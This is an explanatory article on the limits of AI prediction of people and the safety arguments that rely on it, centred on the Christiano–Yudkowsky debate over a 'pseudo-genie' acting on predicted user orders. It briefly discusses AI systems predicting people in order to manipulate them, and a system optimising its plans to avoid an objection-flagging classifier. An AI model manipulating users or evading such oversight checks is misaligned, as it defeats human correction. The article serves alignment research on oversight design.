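# How well AI systems can predict people, and which safety arguments depend on it

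## What limits a prediction about a person, and how accuracy is scored

Predicting people is an everyday use of artificial intelligence. A recommender system predicts which video a viewer will click on, a bank's credit model estimates whether a borrower will repay, and a large language model (such as ChatGPT, which learns to continue text) can predict how a particular voter would answer a poll. Each of these is a predictor, a system that outputs either a guess about what a person will do, say or judge, or a probability for each possibility.

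Some arguments in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, depend on how accurately a system can predict people. Some proposals would have a powerful system act on a prediction of what its user would approve of, so that the user doesn't have to answer every time. Some warnings concern systems that predict people well enough to manipulate them. The accuracy these arguments assume varies enormously. In a few thought experiments the predictor has a complete scan of somebody's brain, while many real predictors have little more than a person's age, gender and politics.

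### Capability and access

Predictions about a person are limited by access, which is the information the predictor receives, and by capability, which is how well it uses that information. Access can range from a few demographic facts to a long interview or brain measurements. Capability grows with a better model, more training or more computation. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), which applies machine learning to economists' models of human choice, describes how a researcher with disappointing predictions can either build a better model from the same facts or look for new facts. Known facts predict the motions of planets well but leave most of the variation in stock prices unexplained, so even an excellent model of the stock market could predict badly.

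Information theory makes the split exact. Suppose the predictor gives a probability to each thing the person might do. Its log loss on one occasion is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually did. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, 25% costs 2 bits, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. On average:

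**expected log loss = H(Y|X) + average KL(p ‖ q)**

Here Y is what the person does, and X is everything the predictor knows about the person and the situation. The true probabilities of Y given X, written p, are the frequencies among all cases that look identical to the predictor, and q is the predictor's own probabilities. The conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average of −Σ p log₂ p, the loss that remains when q equals p. The modelling error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the extra loss from using q instead of p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

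Only more access lowers the first term, and greater capability lowers the second. The ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach with a given level of access, and a near-optimal predictor comes close to it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives such a ceiling for language models from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Retrieved documents, worked examples and tool use can raise this ceiling because they add context, but changes in architecture and extra training cannot. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theory of how models improve with size and data, likewise subtracts the irreducible entropy first and is meant to explain only the remaining loss.

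A small example illustrates the two terms. A reviewer approves or rejects an AI system's outputs. Half the time he is in a good mood and approves 95% of them; the other half he is in a bad mood and approves 25%. A predictor that cannot tell his mood can only give each output a 60% chance of approval. Its best guess is always "approve", which is right 60% of the time, and its loss is 0.97 bits, just below the 1 bit of a coin toss. A predictor that knows his mood guesses "approve" when it is good and "reject" when it is bad. Those guesses are right 95% and 75% of the time, or 85% on average, and its loss is 0.55 bits.

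| What the predictor knows | Chance of approval it states | Accuracy | Conditional entropy (bits) | Modelling error (bits) | Total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not the mood | 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Not the mood | 80% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.15 | 1.12 |
| The mood | 95% or 25% | 85% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| The mood, but ignores it | 60% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

The predictor that wrongly assigns 80% has an extra 0.15 bits of loss, which makes it worse than one that always assigns 50%. Its accuracy does not show this, since its guess is still "approve" every time. The first and last predictors have identical scores, although the first makes the best possible use of its information and needs to be given the mood, while the last already has the mood and needs a better model. A score alone cannot show which of these improvements a predictor needs.

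### Where the ceiling lies

The example assumes the true probabilities, but nobody knows them for real people, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling indirectly. One method is to train a very flexible algorithm on the same information and use its score as the estimate. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends this method and reports that simple economic models came close to the algorithm's score in several studies. It also notes that the algorithm might outperform them with more data, so the method shows only that the ceiling is at least as high as the best score so far.

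The best score so far for predicting a life outcome can be low. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) followed up a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict, among other things, American children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 facts that surveys had collected between birth and age 9. The winning entry reached an R² of 0.19 on children left out of its training data, where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means a perfect prediction. The team then interviewed 40 of the families. The predicted grade average for one boy, Charles, was 3.15, but he reported 1.75. He spent the term that counted attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and no survey at age 9 could have recorded this.

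Lundberg and colleagues divide squared error much as the formula above divides log loss, into irreducible error, which the choice of task and features fixes, and learning error, which also depends on the method. They attribute irreducible error to later events like Charles's move to the basement, to facts that nobody measured, and to facts that the surveys measured too coarsely. The interviews did not turn up a short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for most children. That suggests limited access to relevant facts is a serious obstacle, but 0.19 is still not the ceiling, because the contestants had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from, and a larger training set would reduce learning error. Extra facts can even make a real predictor less accurate, because it has more to learn from the same number of cases.

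Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling error irreducible without specifying what information the predictor has. They reserve the word "aleatoric" for randomness that would survive perfect measurement and a perfect model, call everything else "epistemic", and argue that nobody can know how much of today's error is of each kind. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Lundberg and colleagues define their term relative to a particular task and set of features. But the objection matters for safety arguments, because poor predictions from childhood surveys are little evidence of how well a system could predict someone from ten years of their messages, or from a detailed brain scan (though chaos, the growth of tiny measurement errors into large ones, may leave uncertainty even with the scan). The limit also depends on what is being predicted.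 Yan and Rahal point out that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

Some missing information may not exist anywhere. Majumdar distinguishes a resolvable gap, which someone could close by supplying the right context, from a subjective gap, where there is no determinate correct output, as with a piece of creative writing whose quality depends on who reads it. The subjective gap arguably shrinks for predictions about one named reader, because he will in fact say something and facts about him bear on what he says. It may remain for predictions about what he would say under conditions that never occur.

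### Groups, individuals and the most likely answer

Group prediction means predicting how answers are distributed in a population, and individual prediction means predicting one particular person's answer. Skill at the first implies very little about skill at the second. A predictor that always gives the moody reviewer a 60% chance of approving will get his yearly total of approvals about right, but it can't distinguish this afternoon from any other.

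Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how accurately simulations predict both a group and the individuals in it. They gathered two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults and had a language model answer held-out questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each person would. On 132 shared questions, the public 2022 edition of that survey matched the group's distribution of answers more closely than any simulation did. On average, 7.1% of the answers would have to change to make the survey's distribution match the participants', against 10.6% for the best simulation. But that simulation matched 71.8% of individual answers, while guessing the public survey's most common answer for everybody matched only 56.3%. A safety argument about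 what the public will accept therefore needs different evidence from one about what a particular operator will accept.

Guessing the most common answer for everybody is a crude form of modal prediction, which means always outputting the most likely response. Modal prediction gives the highest accuracy that a set of probabilities allows, but it never produces the less likely responses. Without access to the moody reviewer's mood, a modal predictor would always predict approval and miss the 40% of cases he rejects. The alternative is to sample from calibrated probabilities, meaning that events the predictor rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. Sampling would predict rejections in the right proportion but often in the wrong cases, so its guesses would match the reviewer's decisions only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Modal prediction is therefore suited to making a single best guess,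 but not to estimating how often unusual responses occur.

Language models that imitate people tend to give the most common answer. When Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations twice, the two runs agreed on 96% of survey answers, while the people themselves repeated 80% of theirs after two weeks. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. A conventional statistical classifier that the team trained on survey answers reduced the variation by about as much, so the effect is not limited to language models. In a set of economic games with real money, a model that the team had trained further on other participants' choices achieved the lowest error of any predictor by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

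Calibration alone is also weak evidence that a predictor is good. A predictor that gives a probability of 60% every day is perfectly calibrated about the reviewer. Park and colleagues found that simulations given only a person's demographics produced well-calibrated probabilities but had a skill score of 0.03. A score of 0 means no better than using the whole sample's answer shares as the prediction for each question, and 1 means perfect prediction. With interviews and surveys, the score rose to 0.28.

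### Scoring people against themselves

Because people contradict their own earlier answers, a raw accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret. Normalised accuracy adjusts for this by dividing the predictor's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, so a simulation that matched 79.5% of the first answers would have a normalised accuracy of 1.00. Scores above 1.00 are possible, because a simulation could match the first answers more often than the participants did.

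Normalised accuracy can exceed 1.00. Suppose someone says yes 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. She gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A predictor that always guesses yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or 1.10. When answers are independent, a person's repeat rate equals the accuracy of a predictor that samples from exactly the right probabilities, so that predictor scores 1.00. Always predicting the most likely answer does at least as well.

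A person's two answers are often not independent, which lowers normalised accuracy. If the moody reviewer's two tests fall on unrelated days, he repeats himself 52% of the time, and the predictor that always says "approve" gets a normalised accuracy of 1.15. If he is in the same mood for both tests, he repeats himself 76.5% of the time, and the same predictor gets 0.78. Memory of the first answer has a similar effect. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with earlier reliability estimates for the same questions and found more consistency on 108 of 131, which they attribute partly to memory. They conclude that the retest is a demanding benchmark for the simulations. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the repeat rate is above or below the best achievable accuracy. They lead with raw scores, which seems wise, because one of their normalised personality scores reaches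 1.00 with a raw correlation of 0.86, compared with the participants' own 0.95.

The bottom of the scale misleads as well, because a predictor that knows nothing about individuals can still look respectable. An alternative is completeness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines as the share of the possible error reduction that a model achieves:

**completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)**

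For the moody reviewer, the baseline of always predicting "approve" is wrong 40% of the time, and the best rule that uses his mood is wrong 15% of the time. A predictor that is wrong 25% of the time has a completeness of 60%. Dividing its accuracy by the ceiling (75/85) would make it look better, at 88%. Completeness still requires estimating the lowest possible error, which is difficult.

Whether a score is good enough depends on the purpose, and each of these scores is an average over the inputs in the test. A predictor could be right about 99% of a user's ordinary requests and wrong about every one of the few where a mistake would be disastrous, and a system that searches for unusual options may encounter those few far more often than they appeared in the test. It matters just as much why a predictor falls short. Developers can reduce modelling error with better models and more training,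 but a lack of access persists until somebody collects more information about the person, which may require consent or instruments that do not yet exist. Evaluating any safety argument that relies on predicting people therefore requires knowing what accuracy it needs, on which inputs, and whether the shortfall is due to a lack of capability or of access.

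## Replacing a user's orders with predicted orders: the Christiano–Yudkowsky exchange of 2015

In 2015 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about how accurately an AI system would have to predict its user's orders before it could safely act on the predictions instead. The exchange took place in the comments on *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the website Arbital. Both men wrote there about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

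The article describes a hypothetical system of very general intelligence that carries out a series of limited orders, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie's users decide what is worth doing, and it can stop and ask them what they meant if it recognises that an order is ambiguous.

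### How the pseudo-genie works

Christiano thought that asking people this often would soon become impractical, because a genie needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision. That person may need advice from other AI systems, which also need people to make decisions, so the human effort could grow exponentially.

His alternative starts from any genie that behaves safely with a human involved. Whenever that genie would consult its user or give the user a chance to intervene, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts how the user would respond and acts as if it had received that response.

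Christiano gives more detail in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay about systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin with, say, a 0.001% chance of heads. On heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the system has acted. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads, so the consultation can't stop a bad action. In the comment thread, by contrast, the pseudo-genie carries out the real instruction on the rare occasions when it asks for one. The consultation in the essay gives the predictor a definite event to predict, and it works only if the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land.

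With a 0.001% chance of consulting a person on each decision, a million decisions would lead to about ten consultations. One person could oversee thousands of machines and spend hours on a single decision, so the predicted feedback might be more careful than hurried feedback from somebody watching in real time. Christiano would not reduce the probability to zero, because people who are never consulted forget how to do the job and the predictor needs some examples to learn from. He expects a sophisticated AI to need few examples, because it can use other evidence. If it has heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can infer that they would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak predictor would need to consult people regularly, although many similar systems could share the data.

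### The weak claim and the strong claim

Christiano made two claims about this design. His weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also fail catastrophically. His strong claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong or the real genie would also fail.

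The weak claim is close to a logical truth. If every predicted response matches the one the user would have given, the pseudo-genie receives the same inputs as the genie and does the same things. Christiano called the claim obvious but admitted that its relevance was not obvious, since even the best possible predictor makes mistakes. He hoped that very powerful systems would predict accurately in the situations that actually arise. The strong claim matters more in practice because it allows for ordinary mistakes.

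Christiano defended the proposal by arguing that a system that misjudges its user's wishes will usually do something slightly unwanted for a while, much as it might make any other error in its work. The catastrophe both men worried about was different: an AI that intelligently pursues goals alien to people. He did not expect a pseudo-genie to predict that he would issue instructions that predictably lead to his own death, and avoiding that mistake takes no subtle understanding of human values. In another essay on Arbital, he compared the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a huge crater of "good enough" behaviours. A system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which lets the user correct its remaining errors. He set aside the danger that an AI might believe it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace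 the human, and so make absurd predictions about what "the human" will say next.

Yudkowsky thought that a pseudo-genie might predict fatal instructions, and that even accurate predictions could be fatal. In the Arbital thread he described a system that searches for proposals its user would approve. It correctly predicts approval for a proposal so extreme that the user approves it by mistake and dies. The example shows that a perfect predictor cannot make an unsafe design safe. It does not refute the weak claim, because a real genie that searched in the same way would also kill its user, and Christiano had assumed a safe genie.

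On 31 December 2015, Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the weak claim, with some conditions. The pseudo-genie must not show the user anything different from what the real genie would have shown, and in particular must not introduce new ways of steering the user's answers. He also excluded "mindcrime", which is harm to simulated people inside the predictor, from the catastrophes under discussion. Another condition was that the user must not behave differently for having missed the last 99 questions, which the system only simulated. A user who had answered those questions would remember the answers, and perhaps a growing unease, while a user consulted only at the hundredth has at best read a summary. The pseudo-genie needs to predict the user who answered every question, but its real consultations only provide data about the user who missed the first 99.

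Yudkowsky's main doubt was about accuracy. He did not expect many of the genies we would actually want to build to predict users' orders reliably and verifiably at "all the most critical junctures", so he thought most attempts to convert a genie into a pseudo-genie would fail. He agreed that if a genie could reliably predict every order it was going to receive, and its builders could know this, converting it would probably take much less effort than building it had.

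Yudkowsky argued in the Arbital thread that a genie could be clever enough to be useful and still be bad at predicting its user. His example was a cautious genie that makes a burrito. It could keep side effects to a minimum and report any large ones for its user to check, without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. He thought this kind of caution was plausibly much easier to specify or learn than everything people value. Christiano doubted this because he saw little hope of defining "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call a harm. He therefore expected any genie that could carry out orders safely to predict its user about as well as a pseudo-genie must. Arbital also describes a "behaviorist genie" that would be bad at predicting its user by design, because its designers stop it from modelling minds in any detail.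 Nobody could convert it to follow predicted orders without removing the restriction that was supposed to make it safe.

### The barrels

Yudkowsky's larger objection was to the words "obviously and badly wrong" in the strong claim. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red", and the human is appalled because red is nothing like white.

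The AI's prediction was reasonable. Suppose that before the first barrel it considered every possible proportion of red barrels equally likely. After nine reds, the probability that the tenth is red is 10/11, or about 91%. A more capable AI would have done no better, because nothing the AI had observed distinguished the tenth barrel from the others. It needed access to the inside of the barrel, which the human had. A near-optimal predictor can therefore make a mistake that its user finds ridiculous, and a developer who checked only whether the prediction followed from the data would find nothing wrong.

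Yudkowsky meant the contents of the barrels to stand for "philosophical" degrees of freedom. These are aspects of a person's values or reasoning for which several settings are stable, meaning that an agent with any one of them would keep it on reflection. An agent therefore won't necessarily have the human setting just because it is intelligent. In the thread he mentioned attitudes to blackmail and to Pascal's mugging, in which somebody backs a demand by citing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A user's answers to thousands of ordinary questions might reveal very little about how she would respond to either. Christiano partly conceded this when he wrote that the predictions still depend on the predictor's prior, meaning its assumptions before it sees any data.

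Christiano was less persuaded that such gaps would lead a predictor to kill its user. In the Arbital comments under his essay about the crater, he summarised Yudkowsky's worry as being that a predictor might generalise that the human approves of whatever maximises expected utility, fill in slightly wrong values, and conclude that the human would approve of something lethal. Christiano replied that any human would see this as a "comically bad prediction". He thought the remaining questions were how hard it would be for an AI to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain, and how much of our own confidence comes from being humans who predict other humans.

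That last point seems important, because people can predict each other by consulting their own reactions, and a differently built system can't. But an AI can learn about people from sources other than its user's past orders, as in the example of the boxes. It has plenty of evidence that people object to being killed, though it may have almost none about how its user would respond to a choice that nobody has faced or discussed. The barrels example therefore refutes the strong claim as a general rule, if "obviously wrong" means wrong to the human, but it doesn't show that a pseudo-genie would make the lethal mistakes Christiano considered absurd. A developer who saw nine correct predictions out of nine still couldn't tell whether the tenth case was like the boxes or like the white balls.

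### A remark made once in a hundred rounds

A pseudo-genie can also go wrong without making any single prediction that looks bad. Yudkowsky first imagined a genie whose user checks a plan from ten different angles, with, say, a 40% chance of spotting a fatal flaw at each check. Missing the flaw is then the most likely outcome every time, so a modal predictor lets every flawed plan through. If the checks are independent, the real user would miss the flaw all ten times in only 0.6% of cases (0.6¹⁰). Yudkowsky considered this exact case unlikely because he expected people's misses to be correlated. If the user spots the flaw at either every check or none, the real genie lets 60% of flawed plans through.

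He was more worried about small, systematic errors that add up over time. Suppose there is something important that a user would say in about 1 round of orders out of 100. Predicting that she won't say it in any particular round is correct 99% of the time. If the remark occurs independently in each round, the probability that she makes it at least once in n rounds is

**1 − 0.99ⁿ**

For 100 rounds this is 63%. The modal predictor never produces the remark, however long it runs.

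| Rounds | Real user makes the remark at least once | Modal predictor | Sampling at the true rate of 1% | Sampling at a mistaken rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 0% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0% | over 99.99% | 63% |

Treating the rounds as independent simplifies the arithmetic but weakens the example at 100 rounds, because a real user would stay silent for all of them 37% of the time. If 100 silent rounds are catastrophic, the real genie is already far from safe, and the pseudo-genie only makes a bad design worse. The contrast is much clearer over 1,000 rounds, where the real user stays silent throughout in about one run in 23,000 and the modal predictor does so in every run.

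Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a user who had been silent for 99 rounds would be very likely to speak in the last one, so leaving the remark out would be a large and visible error. But if her remarks are independent, the chance in round 100 is still 1%. The answer would be right for a user who is certain to speak exactly once, with every round equally likely. If she has not yet spoken, her chance of speaking in the next round rises from 1% in round 1 to 2% in round 51, 50% in round 99 and 100% in round 100. A good modal predictor would then produce the remark in round 100. Yudkowsky responded that a system with only partial coverage of human behaviour might well make this error anyway. There might also be no final round, only a gradual decline into disaster over a million simulated rounds.

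The weak claim still holds in these cases, as long as "inaccurate prediction" covers predictions about a whole sequence of rounds. "She will say nothing for 1,000 rounds" is an extremely inaccurate prediction, even though each of the 1,000 predictions it contains is 99% likely to be right. The strong claim fails if it applies to predictions one at a time, because none of them looks obviously or badly wrong. Christiano did not discuss the barrels or the rare remark in his last comment in the thread.

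### Would sampling, or asking the user, solve the problem?

An obvious way to preserve the rare remark is to sample from the predicted distribution instead of always choosing the most likely response. If the remark is sampled at its true rate of 1%, it appears as often as it would with the real user. Accuracy falls only slightly, from 99% of rounds predicted correctly to about 98%.

This works for instructions that only need to be given sooner or later, such as "let's stop and review the whole project", but it fails when an objection has to come at the right moment. Suppose one plan in 100 is dangerous and the user would always recognise it and object, but the predictor can't tell which plan it is. If the predictor samples objections at a rate of 1%, it will object to the dangerous plan only 1% of the time.

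Sampling also reproduces the user's rare bad orders. A person who gives ten orders a day, one in 100,000 of them reckless, would give a reckless order about once in 27 years. A pseudo-genie that samples a million of her orders a day would produce ten reckless ones daily. Even so, sampling may be safer than searching for the order with the best predicted result. Ryan Carey, in a comment under the crater essay on Arbital, suggested that Christiano's argument could work for actions drawn from the range of human actions. A system that optimises can still choose an extreme action that scores well and turns out to be catastrophic.

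Sampling, too, depends on knowing the rare probabilities. The last column of the table shows a predictor that puts the remark at 0.1% instead of 1%. Its average log loss is only about 0.02 bits per round worse than the best possible, so the error would barely show in an overall score. Consulting the real user at random would eventually reveal it, but at Christiano's rate of 0.001% this could take a very long time. A million rounds provide about ten consultations, and there is a 90% chance that a user who makes the remark 1% of the time wouldn't make it in any of them. It takes about 300 consultations without the remark, or 30 million rounds, before a rate of 1% starts to look implausible (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). Sharing data between systems would shorten the wait.

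Instead of asking the user at random, the pseudo-genie could ask whenever it is uncertain. Christiano came close to proposing this in the Arbital thread. He thought a classifier trained to flag instructions with a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection could catch most of the instructions a human would object to. He added that this might fail if the system optimised its plans to avoid being flagged.

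Asking works well when the predictor can tell which plans the user might object to. If it can identify five plans in every 100 that each have a 20% chance of drawing an objection, and knows the other 95 are fine, asking about those five catches every objectionable plan. But if every plan carries the same 1% chance, a threshold of 1% means asking every time, which turns the pseudo-genie back into a genie, and any higher threshold means never asking.

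The pseudo-genie could also keep a running total of the chance that the real user would have spoken up. After 69 rounds with a 1% chance each, the total is slightly over 50%, so the system could call her. But if it asks her only about round 69, the chance that she makes the remark is still 1%. It would have to show her the whole record, which would use up much of the time the system was supposed to save. She would also be reviewing decisions she was not present for, some of them irreversible.

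In the barrel example, whether the AI asks depends on how sure it has to be before it acts. At 91% confidence, it would ask about the tenth barrel with a threshold of 95%, but not with one of 90%. After 99 red barrels its confidence would be 99%, and it wouldn't ask with either threshold. A long run of correct predictions makes the system less likely to ask, unless it has evidence that the next case is different. The genie has the same problem, because it can clarify an order only if it recognises the ambiguity. Asking corrects only the errors that the predictor makes with low confidence. Random consultations would help because they don't depend on the predictor's confidence, but they would have to be far more frequent than one in 100,000 to catch a rare mistake before it did harm. Yudkowsky took the barrel example as a reason to keep humans in the loop.

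### Where they agreed and where they differed

Both men accepted that, under Yudkowsky's conditions, a safe genie plus sufficiently accurate predictions of its user would give a safe pseudo-genie. Both also treated misprediction as a safety problem. Christiano's summary of a $50,000 research grant, in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023, though the project is older), lists two problems to solve: avoiding harm from "incorrectly predicting the human operator" and helping people oversee decisions too complex for them to understand unaided.

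Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how accurate the predictions had to be. Yudkowsky wanted them to be "really actually accurate", not just reasonable given the data so far. A reasonable prediction makes nearly the best use of the information available to the predictor, but it can still be wrong if that information is too poor to allow an accurate one. He thought that complete coverage might be possible with a molecular-level examination of a programmer's brain, though this would involve some mindcrime. Christiano expected much less to be enough. In his Arbital essay on the design, he argued that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, so good enough predictors will certainly exist by the time AI reaches broadly human level. This follows if a human-level predictor makes only the mistakes a sensible person would make about somebody else, and if those mistakes are harmless, but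 Yudkowsky doubted both conditions.

They also disagreed about why humans should be involved. Christiano argued in the Arbital thread that people would contribute only abilities that early AI systems lack, such as understanding other people, so a strictly superhuman AI would not need them. Yudkowsky thought that people also contribute the right settings for the philosophical degrees of freedom, and that a brilliant AI could lack those settings. He compared building a safe superhuman AI to building a space shuttle, which one faulty seal can destroy, and suspected that Christiano did not share his sense that enough seemingly minor flaws make death certain. Christiano attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research rather than different levels of optimism.

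In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano suggested that they could at least agree that it is an empirical question which parts of the problem are hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried that nobody could answer it before the stage at which mistakes become fatal. A simple system might appear to have learned a concept perfectly because its test questions were the same kind as its training questions, and its results would not show how a much more capable system would handle new kinds. A useful test would therefore need questions unlike any in the training data, and enough of them to detect responses that occur 1% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) reports that no agreed measure exists even for orders that people actually give, and proposes one for the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. Testing a pseudo-genie would require a harder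 measurement, which compares what the AI did with what the user would have asked for.

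## A complete brain scan: what it would allow and where chaos limits it

Yudkowsky thought a predictor might cover everything a person could say if it examined their brain molecule by molecule. Three years earlier, Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) used an imagined, nearly perfect model of a person to define a goal for an AI.

### A goal defined by a model of a person

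"Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal, instead of stating the goal directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* contains a simple version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the user would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano wanted a definition exact enough to write as a computer program, which would output the utility if somebody ran it for long enough. *Superintelligence 21*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, outlines the construction:

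1. Researchers collect high-resolution data about a real person, such as what she perceives and how she responds.
2. They define a virtual person as the simplest system that would match the data.
3. They describe a favourable setting in which the virtual person has a large amount of computing power and can create copies of herself.
4. The AI's goal is whatever she would report valuing in that setting.

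Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The program can define a goal without anyone running it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares the definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is definite but which nobody can calculate exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate that number closely without listing the primes, and the AI would likewise have to estimate what the virtual person would conclude. Some early readers of the proposal worried that the AI might find no shortcut and would use enormous resources running the program. Others hoped that an AI as clever as people could reason about the outcome as people do,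 and could learn more by watching or asking them.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every simplification in the model is also an ethical decision. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but being able to feel hungry may also help people sympathise with those who suffer. This objection is weaker for the second step than for the third. If the model is supposed to predict a particular person, leaving out hunger is an error wherever it makes the predictions worse. But data can't settle how long the virtual person ought to reflect, or whether she should be hungry while reflecting.

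### When the simplest description is not of the person

Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) had already described how the second step could go wrong. Definitions of this kind usually measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might not be a model of that person.

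Suppose writing down a brain takes a trillion bits, while the laws of physics and the starting state of a deterministic universe fit into a few thousand. A short program could then simulate the whole universe and specify the person's location, since selecting one location out of 10^100 takes only about 332 bits. In a universe with random events, the program would also have to list the outcomes that affected the person, which could make it much longer. The program would match the data perfectly, but it would contain no separate model of the person that anyone could move to a favourable setting.

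The shortest program might also describe somebody who is simulating the person. An agent with far greater resources could run a copy of the whole experiment and alter the person's surroundings to control the results without her noticing. It would have an obvious reason to do this if it expected an AI to adopt those results as its goal. Christiano considered changes to the measure of simplicity that might solve some of these problems but did not seem to solve them in general. In 2015 he set aside a related danger, that a pseudo-genie might believe it was inside a hostile simulation.

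A better scan would not remove these hazards, and neither would any other increase in access or capability, because the fault is in the definition. More data rules out mistaken models of the person, but it can't rule out an accurate program for the universe, which matches every observation anyone could make of her.

### Are minds too fragile to specify?

Another objection was that small errors in a model of a brain could greatly change its behaviour. People who doubt that programmers can write down human values often point out that values are fragile, because a specification that omits one component may lead to something worthless. A critic replied that minds are fragile too. A small dose of LSD can convince someone they can fly, and damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can change their moral judgements. Finding the simplest description of a brain that still behaves like that brain might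 therefore be as hard as teaching an AI human values directly.

Christiano answered that fragility makes it easier to specify a person precisely. If slightly wrong models behave very differently from the real person, observations of that person will quickly rule them out. He compared the brain to a computer, which fails if random bits of its memory flip. This affects predictions of the computer only if we expect bits to flip.

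His answer works for errors that affect the behaviour in the data. It doesn't help researchers choose between two models that agree on everything they recorded and differ only after years of reflection, when the virtual person faces questions nobody has asked her. Those models are like Yudkowsky's barrels, which contained red balls until the tenth. Detailed brain data could distinguish some models that behavioural data cannot, but only if somebody can work out which physical differences would eventually matter.

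Christiano later considered the modelling half of the proposal mostly superseded and thought the box around the person had never really been necessary. He gave more weight to the other half, which determines a person's values by asking what she would do in a favourable environment. In a later version, he replaced the hypothetical person with real people in possible futures, each protected by their own AI. He did this partly because an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about the abstract program of 2012, but would have to be good at predicting the future anyway. He also distrusted conclusions from hypothetical people living in conditions unlike any real person's. Even in the new version, he expected the AI to reason abstractly about these future people without predicting any of their statements in detail.

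### How quickly a forecast decays

A real predictor would have to start from a measurement of the brain, and every measurement has limited precision. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this imprecision limits how well any intelligence, however great, can predict. Their post introduced an investigation by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

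The argument rests on chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties in a system, even if the system follows exact laws. The weather is the usual example. Simulations predict it well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical averages for the same place. In pinball, too, a tiny difference in where the ball starts becomes a large one after a few bounces.

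The Lyapunov time measures how quickly this happens. Measured in seconds per bit, it is the time in which the uncertainty doubles, so that the forecast loses one binary digit of precision. An uncertainty of δ₀ at the start becomes, after t seconds,

**δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/τ)**

where τ is the Lyapunov time. The formula applies while the uncertainty is still small. A measurement that is k times as precise therefore extends the forecast by

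**τ × log₂ k**

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives a Lyapunov time of 0.3–0.5 seconds per bit for the brain's electrical activity during an epileptic seizure. A millionfold improvement in precision is about 20 bits (2²⁰ ≈ 1 million), so it extends a prediction by 6–10 seconds. For a small network of guinea pig neurons, the same source gives 5–10 milliseconds per bit, so the same improvement adds at most a fifth of a second.

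| Improvement in measurement | Bits gained | Extra forecast at 5–10 milliseconds per bit | Extra forecast at 0.3–0.5 seconds per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 5–10 milliseconds | 0.3–0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 0.05–0.1 seconds | 3–5 seconds |
| 1 million times | 20 | 0.1–0.2 seconds | 6–10 seconds |
| 1 trillion times | 40 | 0.2–0.4 seconds | 12–20 seconds |

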